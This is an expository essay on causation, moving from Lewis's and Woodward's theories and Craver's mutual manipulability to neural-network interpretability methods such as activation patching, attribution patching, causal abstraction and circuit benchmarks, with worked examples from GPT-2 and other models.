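Lewis and Woodward agree that the storm does not depend on the barometer's needle, because both consider what would happen if the needle moved while the pressure stayed the same. Lewis supposes that a small miracle moves the needle, while Woodward, like Pearl, supposes that an intervention cuts the needle off from its usual causes. Woodward suggests that Lewis's ranking of similarities, which can look arbitrary, works as well as it does because it picks out roughly the relationships that people could use to control things.

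Lewis and Woodward disagree about reduction. Lewis wanted to say what causation consists in, using only laws, particular facts and the similarity of worlds. If he succeeded, he explained something that Woodward takes for granted. Some of Woodward's critics also hold that something must make a counterfactual true, such as a law of nature, and we might then define causes by laws and leave interventions out. Woodward agrees that something usually explains why a counterfactual is true, as biochemistry might explain why a drug would help patients. But he doubts that anyone has described laws or mechanisms without relying on counterfactuals.

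According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Alexander Reutlinger argues that Lewis's miracles can do everything Woodward wants from interventions. We could imagine a miracle setting $X$ to various values and ask whether $Y$ would change, without asking whether anything could meet the four conditions for an intervention. Entangled particles count against this view. A conservation law relates their spins, so a miracle that changed one spin would seem to change the other, and by this standard one spin would cause the other. Most physicists deny that it does, because nobody can set one particle's spin and use it to control the other's. Woodward can agree with them if he requires interventions to be possible in a suitable sense, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly what sense that is.

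Lewis and Woodward also treat some counterfactuals differently. Suppose that $Y$ is 3 only when $X$ is exactly 1.5, and that $X$ is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's theory, "if $X$ were between 1 and 3, $Y$ would be 3" is true, because the actual world is always the closest one. Woodward counts it as false, since most ways of setting $X$ between 1 and 3 would give a different result. His answer seems better for someone who wants to know what setting $X$ within that range would do.

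Lewis needed chains of events to handle preemption in the case of the two assassins. Pearl, Woodward and others can instead hold fixed the fact that the second assassin did not shoot, so that whether the dictator dies depends on what the first one does. They can handle the case of Suzy and Billy in the same way, by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. This requires a variable for whether his rock hit, because in a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, Suzy's and Billy's throws play exactly the same role.

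A defender of Lewis can fairly object that whether Suzy broke the bottle does not depend on which variables someone chose to write down. The reply is that a model without the hits is poor because it leaves out facts that matter. That seems right, but we recognise the model as poor partly because we already know that Suzy broke the bottle. Lewis had a similar problem with deciding which alterations of a throw are "too distant". Woodward at least requires people to state their choices, which makes the choices easier to check. For someone investigating a particular system, this is probably more useful than a reduction of causation, even though it leaves Lewis's question about what causation is unanswered.

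The PEGGY II team reversed their laser's polarisation at random, which guarded against breaking Woodward's fourth condition and so let them conclude that an electron's spin affects how often it scatters. Hacking argued from such manipulation that electrons are real. Neither conclusion guarantees the other. For example, an engineer can show that injecting more holes into a semiconductor changes the current without settling whether holes are real entities.

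### Parts and wholes

Biologists often want to know which parts of an animal are responsible for something it does. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver extended Woodward's ideas to this question. On his view, called mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. For example, the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, would belong to the mechanism for a rat's navigation of a maze if damaging it made the rat worse at finding its way and setting the rat to run the maze made cells there active.

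Craver requires interventions to work in both directions in order to exclude background conditions. Stopping someone's heart stops her reading, but getting her to read hardly changes her heartbeat, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for reading. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, note that Craver's account is popular partly because it seems to fit the way life scientists do experiments.

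A whole is not separate from its parts. When the rat runs the maze, the activity in its hippocampus is part of the running, not an effect of it. An intervention on the whole should affect the part only by way of the whole, but any change to the whole includes changes to some of its parts. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that this leaves Craver with two bad options. If he applies Woodward's conditions strictly, nobody can intervene on the whole, so nothing counts as part of a mechanism. If he allows that such interventions meet the conditions, then parts and wholes cause each other, although being part of something is not a way of causing it.

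Woodward holds that an intervention on a whole may change its parts at the same time. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, points out that if we forbade this, nothing described at a higher level could cause anything. We can't raise a gas's temperature while its molecules move exactly as before, but the temperature can still make a balloon expand. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that philosophers who conclude that only the lowest level causes anything are holding the wrong things fixed.

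Relaxing the conditions lets temperature count as a cause of other things, but it doesn't tell us which parts belong to a mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that it also stops experiments from providing evidence about this. An intervention that changes both the rat's behaviour and its hippocampus might just be having two separate effects, and philosophers call interventions that change several things at once "fat-handed". Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add a test of whether every way of changing the behaviour also changes some of the proposed parts. If many attempts fail to change the behaviour without changing any of those parts, the best explanation may be that the behaviour consists partly in what the parts do. This evidence is indirect, and a cleverer experimenter might still find a way to change the behaviour alone.

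Others think Craver's account needs less repair. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses fat-handed interventions to interpret experiments across levels, and concludes that the conflict with Woodward is only apparent. Krickel also defends mutual manipulability after examining the fat-handed approaches. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the critics confuse being part of a mechanism with how we discover that something is part of one. They treat experiments in the two directions as evidence that something is a part, and say that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the conditions that start the behaviour and those that end it. For example, putting the rat in the maze causes activity in its hippocampus, which helps it reach the exit.

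This reply seems the most promising, because every step in it is ordinary causation between distinct events, and nobody has to change the whole without changing its parts. But what counts as a part then depends on where we say the behaviour begins and ends. If the behaviour is running the maze and not just choosing the route, the rat's leg muscles, and probably its heart, also lie between the start and the finish.

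## Testing one component of a neural network

Researchers test a component of a neural network by overwriting its activation and seeing how the output changes. The methods differ in where the new value comes from and how far its effects can spread.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with something uninformative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the usual replacements as zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input. The choice can affect the result. If the output gets much worse, the component mattered, but ablation alone doesn't show what it contributed.

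Activation patching is more specific, because it takes the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in a chosen respect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of verbs that agree with their subjects. A model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The manager", and "are" to "is" after "The managers". To test one component, a researcher does the following:

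1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation. This is the corrupted run.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are". This is the clean run.
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
4. Compare the preferences from steps 2 and 3.

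The usual measure of preference is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\text{logit}(\textit{is}) - \text{logit}(\textit{are}) = \ln\frac{P(\textit{is})}{P(\textit{are})}.$$

A difference of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means "is" is about 20 times as likely as "are". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that makes every verb more likely, leaves the difference unchanged.

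Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting the clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the original answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this "denoising" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and use "noising" for putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Noising shows which activations were necessary for the behaviour, and denoising shows which were sufficient to restore it.

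More than one component can be "sufficient" in this sense. Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that identifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the pitches in a recording change over time. On a recording of rain, the logit for "vacuum cleaner" was 0.002. When they inserted the first MLP's activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner, that logit rose to 7.753 and the network's answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". Patching the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer.

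Current software offers these tests as standard options. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The library uses noising by default and takes the clean and corrupted inputs from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It then divides each effect by the original difference in score, so an effect of 1 means the patch removed the whole difference.

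### A worked example

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = 3a + 2b,$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the clean input be (1, 1) and the corrupted input (0, 1).

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 5 |
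| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with the corrupted $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with the corrupted $b$ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted, with the clean $a$ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted, with the clean $b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Patching the corrupted $a$ into the clean run lowers the output from 5 to 2, so the effect of $a$ is 3. Patching the corrupted $b$ instead lowers the output to 3, so the effect of $b$ is 2. The two effects add up to the whole difference of 5 between the runs, and patching clean values into the corrupted run gives the same two effects.

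The result is this tidy only because the output is a sum. Suppose the output were $(3a + 2b)^2$, which is 25 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Putting the corrupted $a$ into the clean run would lower the output by 21, but putting the clean $a$ into the corrupted run would raise it by only 9. For $b$ the figures would be 16 and 4. The effects would add up to 37 in one direction and 13 in the other, though the total difference is 25. There would then be no single answer to how much of the output is due to $a$. In other networks, a component that matters may show no effect, for example because another component would have been enough to produce the same output without it.

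### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write $x$ for the clean input, $x'$ for the corrupted input, and $z(x)$ for the activation of component $z$ on input $x$. Let $y(x;\, z \leftarrow v)$ be the output on $x$ when an experimenter overwrites $z$ with $v$. There are three effects to measure:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= y(x) - y(x'),\\
\text{indirect effect through } z &= y(x) - y(x;\, z \leftarrow z(x')),\\
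\text{direct effect, bypassing } z &= y(x) - y(x';\, z \leftarrow z(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

Noising measures the indirect effect. To find the direct effect, we change the input but hold the component at its clean value, so that the change can only reach the output by other routes. In the worked example, the indirect effect through $a$ is 3. If we switch to the corrupted input and hold $a$ at 1, the output falls from 5 to 3, so the direct effect is 2. The two effects add up to the total effect of 5. If we squared the output, the indirect effect would be 21 and the direct effect 16, which do not add up to the total effect of 25.

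These definitions come from Pearl's work on mediation. In his example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. When researchers patch a component, they treat it like the aspirin, as something that lies between a cause and its effect.

The indirect effect through a component includes its effects through later components. Researchers use path patching to isolate one route. Suppose we add a unit $c = 4a$ to the example and make the output $y = 3a + 2b + c$, which is 9 on the clean input. If we patch in the corrupted $a$ and let the network recompute $c$, the output falls by 7. If we instead hold $c$ at its clean value of 4, the output falls by only 3, which is the effect of $a$ along its own connection to the output. The other 4 goes through $c$.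 Changing $a$ while holding $c$ fixed is Woodward's test for a direct cause.

### Miracles, interventions and contrasts

In the clean run of the worked example, $x_1$ is 1, so the network's rule makes $a$ equal to 1. A patch sets $a$ to 0 while leaving $x_1$ at 1. Everything before the patch stays the same, the rule is broken only at $a$, and everything afterwards follows the rules again. Lewis's small miracles have the same structure, except that he had to allow a short transition before the change. A patch doesn't need a transition because the experimenter can change the number instantly.

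A patch also meets Woodward's four conditions almost automatically. The experimenter alone sets the component's activation, and overwriting it affects the output only through that activation. The new value comes from another run, so nothing in the clean run influences both the choice of value and the output. The other causes of the output keep their clean values unless they depend on the patched component. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (0, 1) is a much worse test of $a$, because it also changes $b$.

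The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defining a causal effect as the difference between two settings of $X$ in the same background circumstances $B$:

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}.$$

The background to a patch is the rest of the run, which is why patching in the two directions can give different results. With the squared output, changing $a$ has a larger effect when $b$ is 1, as in the clean run, than when $b$ is 0.

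Lewis's and Woodward's theories can give different answers when an experimenter overwrites many components at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* discusses an event $C$ that causes $E$ and many other events. Woodward says that $E$ would still have happened if none of the others had, because $C$ would still have happened and caused it. Lewis's ranking seems to imply that $E$ would not have happened, since preventing $C$ takes one miracle, whereas breaking its link to each of the other events takes many. Overwriting a hundred components while leaving the input alone matches Woodward's reading, in which the common cause still happens. Mueller says that this kind of research assumes Lewis's counterfactual theory, but Woodward's and Pearl's theories are better suited to tests on many components.

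The corrupted input also determines which question the experiment answers, as the alternative did when Lewis asked why he had gone to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Patching between "The manager" and "The managers" helps explain why the model predicted "is" rather than "are". If a component signals that a verb should come next, its activation may be the same on both inputs. Patching it would then change nothing, even if the model needed it to predict "is". To find that component, a researcher would need a corrupted input where the next word should not be a verb.

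### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues credit Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with making this approach popular. Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave the models prompts like "The nurse said that" and measured bias by a ratio of probabilities. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change,

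$$\frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 \approx \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when the prompt says "man". They did this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. For example, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer.

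In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, patching 10 heads had as large an effect as patching all 144. The first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. An untrained copy of the network had a total effect of 0.12 on the profession prompts, compared with 112 for the trained one, so the bias came from training.

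These results suggest that a small part of the network accounts for most of the bias, but they don't show that the rest is irrelevant. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, which helps explain how the 10 strongest heads could match the effect of all 144.

For the heads, the separate effects added up to nearly the same total as patching all of them together. For the neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons amplify one another. Some of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If each of ten neurons independently doubled the ratio, each would have an effect of 1, but together they would have an effect of $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$. On a logarithmic scale, such as a difference between logits, the ten contributions would add up, which is a good reason to use logit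 differences. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other measures, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

### How GPT-2 small picks out a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified important components and worked out how they fit together. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. To make the corrupted inputs, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer.

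The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching. To test one head's direct effect, they ran the model on the original sentence and a corrupted one. They then reran the original with that head's activation from the corrupted sentence, freezing every other head at its original value and letting the MLPs recompute. The change could therefore reach the final residual stream directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads. They measured the resulting logit difference and averaged it over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

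Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect. Three of them raised the right answer's score, and Wang and colleagues called these name mover heads. These heads placed an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers applied the heads' weights to the vectors for various names. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the right answer's score.

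Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These rely on earlier heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

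The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues patched the four heads with activations from several kinds of altered sentence. The logit difference was 3.55 without a patch. It fell to 2.45 when the altered sentence had different names in the same positions. It fell to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John", when "John" was still the repeated name but the first "John" and "Mary" were swapped. Both the name and the position affect the output, but position has the larger effect, which the researchers could find out only by comparing the same heads on several contrasts.

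The full circuit contains 26 heads, including backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. It makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a text position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the successful prediction is still some evidence that they described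 the heads correctly. Their account is incomplete, however, because they studied only attention heads, and the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong. The paper reports an accuracy of about 80%, far below 99.3%, presumably because its measure involved more than comparing the logits of the two names.

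### Faster estimates and how accurate they are

Exact patching needs a new run for every component on every input. This is manageable for 144 heads, but one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023. It needs one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation that finds how fast the output changes when each activation changes slightly. The estimated change in the output from patching $z$ is

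$$\hat{\Delta}_z = \nabla_z y \cdot \bigl(z(x') - z(x)\bigr),$$

which is the rate of change multiplied by the size of the patch. This assumes that the rate stays the same all the way. In the worked example it does, so the estimate for $a$ is $3 \times (-1) = -3$, which is exactly right. With the squared output, the rate at the clean input is 30, so the estimate is −30 when the true change is −21.

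Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of a model and a task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each case, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the true effects. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who checked only the top 20 by attribution patching would have missed it.

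According to Zhang and Wang, the main source of error is that the rest of the network responds nonlinearly to the patch. Their correction adds a term for how the rate itself changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_z + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. With the squared output, this term is 9 for $a$, which turns −30 into the correct −21. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they split the patch into five smaller steps. It doesn't always work so well. For Pythia-410M, another small language model, a single step raised the error on that task from 22% to 47%, though five steps lowered it to 18%. On tasks that involve recalling facts, errors stayed above 30% even with five steps.

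Another approach is to measure some components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured 256 neurons in each layer they tested. Some were a representative sample, and the researchers added the median error in that sample to every estimate they had not checked. The others were the neurons with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. But both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who only wants to identify those. The researchers also tried reusing errors from earlier prompts to correct estimates of a component's average effect. This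 cut the error by at least 75% on recalling facts, but raised it by 52% for one model on the indirect object task.

Attribution patching estimates the results of exact patching, and its estimates can be good for one model and useless for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance.

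*Weight Patching* (2026) tests a related method, which transfers a component's weights between models, and treats gradient estimates as a way to screen components before exact tests. The estimates took a few seconds for heads, compared with hundreds or thousands for exact tests, and found about two thirds of the components that the exact tests ranked highest. Screening this way seems sensible, but exact tests on a shortlist can only catch components that the estimates ranked too high. To find out how many they ranked too low, researchers also need to run exact tests on some of the components left off the list.

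## Testing a whole account of how a network computes something

Patching can show that an attention head matters without showing what it does. Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of GPT-2 small's heads one at a time, with a different experiment for each. A more systematic approach is to write down the algorithm the network supposedly follows and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

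### Making the same swap in the algorithm and the network

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone thinks that the network first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$, and that a certain group of neurons holds $S$. To test this, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Here $S$ is 3 and the output is 6.
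2. Run the algorithm on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record $S$, which is 9.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but set $S$ to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the group of neurons with their activations from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is again 12.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this an interchange intervention. On the network, it is ordinary activation patching, but the researcher can now compare the result with an exact prediction. If the neurons had no effect, the output would still be 6, and if they held the final sum, it would be 15.

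One correct result can be a coincidence. Suppose that the network really computes $T = y + z$ first, and that these neurons hold $T$. The swap would then replace 5 with 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12, exactly as the wrong hypothesis predicts. The Stanford AI Lab's own base input, (1, 3, 5), separates the two hypotheses, because with the same source input they predict 14 and 12. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the proportion that come out as predicted, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If $h$ is the group of neurons, $\mathcal{N}$ the network, $\mathcal{A}$ the algorithm, and $(b, s)$ one of $n$ pairs of base and source inputs,

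$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\mathcal{N}(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)) = \mathcal{A}(b;\, S \leftarrow S(s))\,\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the inputs were random digits from 0 to 9 and the neurons held $T$, the wrong hypothesis would score only 6.7%.

This proportion is a practical stand-in for a stricter relation, causal abstraction. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, leaves the remaining neurons unassigned, and specifies which activations count as which values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if

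$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention itself. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. IIA is more lenient because it compares only the outputs and allows partial success.

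Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy the strict relation. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and its output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Four neurons in the first hidden layer hold the result for one pair, and four others hold the result for the other. Geiger and colleagues confirmed by computer that every interchange intervention had the right effect.

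Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations from another input with the same $S$, instead of changing $S$. If $S$ is all that matters about $x$ and $y$, then giving the neurons their activations from (0, 3, 8) should leave the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6. The researcher also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

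### Learning where a variable is

When researchers train a network instead of building it by hand, its variables may not line up with neurons. Suppose that the adding network has two neurons with activations

$$n_1 = 0.8S - 0.6z, \qquad n_2 = 0.6S + 0.8z,$$

and that its output is $0.2n_1 + 1.4n_2$, which equals $S + z$. Swapping $n_1$ alone, with the inputs from before, gives 6.6, and swapping $n_2$ alone gives 14.4. Neither result is 12, so it looks as if the hypothesis has failed. But $S$ equals $0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2$, so it lies along a direction that runs between the two neurons. If we rotate the axes to line up with $S$ and $z$, replace only $S$, and rotate back, the neurons' activations become 5.4 and 7.8, and the output is 12.

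Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. The researcher decides how many rotated coordinates to give each variable and starts with a random rotation $Q$. Each swap replaces the base activations $h(b)$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q\bigl(P\,Q^{\top}h(s) + (I - P)\,Q^{\top}h(b)\bigr),$$

where $P$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and discards the rest. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$ until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues used this method to find the shape-matching algorithm in a trained network whose weights gave no visible sign of it.

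The search uses the algorithm's answers as its training target, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence. Researchers need to test the rotation on new pairs, just as they test a probe on new inputs.

### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a less detailed hypothesis, because it names the components and connections that carry out a task but need not specify what each one computes. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for GPT-2 small by three standards. It is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when they replace everything outside it with averages. It is complete if removing any set of its components affects the circuit and the whole model in the same way. It is minimal if removing any one component noticeably changes the circuit's performance, at least once some set of other components has been removed.

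A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, a circuit that contains only one of them still reproduces the answer. If that component is removed, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, but the full model can, because it still has the other component.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measure faithfulness as a fraction:

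$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit, and 0 with every component replaced, $f$ is 0.75.

It is usually easier to score well with a larger circuit, so the benchmark evaluates each method on a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. One score averages $f$ over these sizes. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that favour the wrong answer can outperform the model. The other score averages the distance between $f$ and 1. It is 0 when the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, at every size, so it is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

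### What the benchmark found

The benchmark's tasks are picking out the indirect object in a sentence, adding and subtracting one- and two-digit numbers, and answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion weights. The table gives some of the average distances from perfect faithfulness, so lower numbers are better.

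| Method for choosing the circuit | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, indirect object | Llama-3.1, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of connections, in five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

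Exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5, which is surprising because the other methods only estimate its results. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that it tests one connection at a time, and that the separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

They also trained a network to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. The best method ranked a real connection above an irrelevant one 81% of the time. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A good faithfulness score on one model therefore does not guarantee that a method will find the true circuit in another.

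The benchmark also tests methods that look for a particular variable, and adds a task about the countries, continents and languages of cities. DAS generally did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the algorithm. On the colour questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. In Llama-3.1, DAS located the position variable with an average IIA of 77% across layers and 91% in the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

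The results were much worse for addition, where the hypothesis was that models carry the one, as children learn to do. If so, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Intervening at the best layer of Llama-3.1 produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases, and Gemma-2's results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

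Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later scores from a competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods raised the average of $f$ for GPT-2 small on indirect objects from 1.85, the score for five-step attribution patching, to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. This produced some of the most faithful circuits, but on the colour questions with Llama-3.1 the average distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Variants of DAS with a nonlinear step raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The only variant tried on the carry variable did no better than DAS.

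### Attribution graphs

All these tests of variables need someone to think of the algorithm first. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic instead try to find the algorithm by examining the model. They train a substitute for a language model, in which more interpretable features replace the neurons in the MLPs. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute gives the same output. With the attention patterns fixed, the features affect one another additively. The researchers draw the strongest effects as an attribution graph.

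In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as it should if it first finds the state and then looks up its capital.

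Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying. Even a successful graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did, or what the correction contributes.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even if an explanation passes all these tests, a different explanation of the same behaviour might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true,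 or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. This search found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

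As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

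The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and XOR has only four possible inputs. Many of these circuits would presumably fail a test of completeness, since the parts they leave out may also affect the output. Choosing the smallest circuit would not settle which explanation is right, because Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained when they selected for simplicity. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account.

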